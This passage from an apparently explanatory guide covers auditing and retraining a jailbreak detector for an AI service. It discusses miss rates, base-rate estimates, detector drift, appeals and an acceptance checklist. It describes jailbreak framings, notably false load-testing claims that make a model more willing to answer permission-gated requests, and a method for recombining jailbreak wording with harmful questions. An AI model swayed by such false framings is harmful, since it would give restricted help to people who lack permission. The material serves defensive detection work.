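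Once the detector is running, the service can easily review flagged requests, but to find the misses it also has to audit requests that the detector did not flag. In the two-stage example, 145 disguised requests remain among nearly a million unflagged ones. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged requests would probably find none, but that result would also be compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 disguised requests per million.

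Auditors can learn more by oversampling the requests most likely to contain misses. Suppose 100 of the 145 misses are among 10,000 unflagged requests that combine a testing claim with a sensitive core request. Auditors who review 1,000 of those at random should find about ten misses, and can multiply by ten to estimate the total for the group. They still need a smaller random sample of everything else, because new framings may not resemble the ones they expect. They also need evidence about targets and permission, not just the text of the requests.

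An estimate of the base rate from flags alone is too fragile to replace these audits. It uses the same correction as for an automated judge:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

The first-stage detector flags 1.089 percent of requests, which gives an estimated base rate of 0.1 percent if its false positive rate is exactly 1 percent. If the true false positive rate is 0.9 percent, the estimate more than doubles.

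Framings also change over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

Retraining the detector every week on its own labels reduced the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector, but someone making false testing claims probably would. If the detector labels a false claim of load testing as honest and then trains on that label, it can become more confident in the mistake.

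Piet and colleagues also describe a way to find unfamiliar jailbreaks. A program separates the jailbreak wording from the harmful question, combines it with other known harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks at a 1 percent false positive rate, but it found some new types that the retrained detector missed.

To test a new framing, the builder can put it around several requests that are allowed only with permission, then compare the model's answers with and without it. The requests should relate to the framing, because a false claim of load testing would not persuade a model to answer an unrelated question about poisons. If the framing makes the model more willing to help, an analyst should look at the accounts using it. The detector should not block the framing automatically, because honest testers may have been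 the first to use it.

Comparisons between products also need repeating. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, July 2025) reported that general models, when simply asked whether a question was harmful, did much better than specialized products. Less than a year later, Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialized systems matched the best general models on plain harmful content, though general models still did better on jailbreaks. Both the benchmark and the products had changed, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but a buyer relying on the older ranking could have made a poor choice.

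Appeals help reviewers find false positives, but like complaints they don't give a false positive rate, because professionals who depend on the system are more likely to appeal than students are. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of flags that nobody appealed, and measure how long honest people waited for a correction.

A successful appeal should enter the training data only after someone has confirmed the fact it depends on. Otherwise, a liar who persuades a reviewer also trains the detector to accept the lie. Before releasing a retrained version, the builder can run it alongside the current one, without letting it make decisions, and examine the requests the two classify differently. The new version should also pass the old tests, because training on a new framing can cause the detector to flag genuine work again.

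### Acceptance checklist

Before the detector starts making decisions, the service should be able to confirm the following:

- The test set contains harmless and prohibited core requests, each with and without a testing claim, and its labels follow the service's own rules.
- The results include recall and the false positive rate with confidence intervals, and precision at several plausible base rates.
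- At least 300 requests come from genuine testers, whose false positive rate appears separately.
- Some framings and core requests are new, and enough of the new requests are harmless to measure false flags.
- People have checked a sample of answers from the full service, including answers that the automated judge called safe.
- The threshold follows from written estimates of what each error costs.
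- People who could adapt to refusals have tested the service with a fixed number of attempts.
- Named staff are responsible for audits, appeals and retraining, and can restore the previous version if the new one fails.
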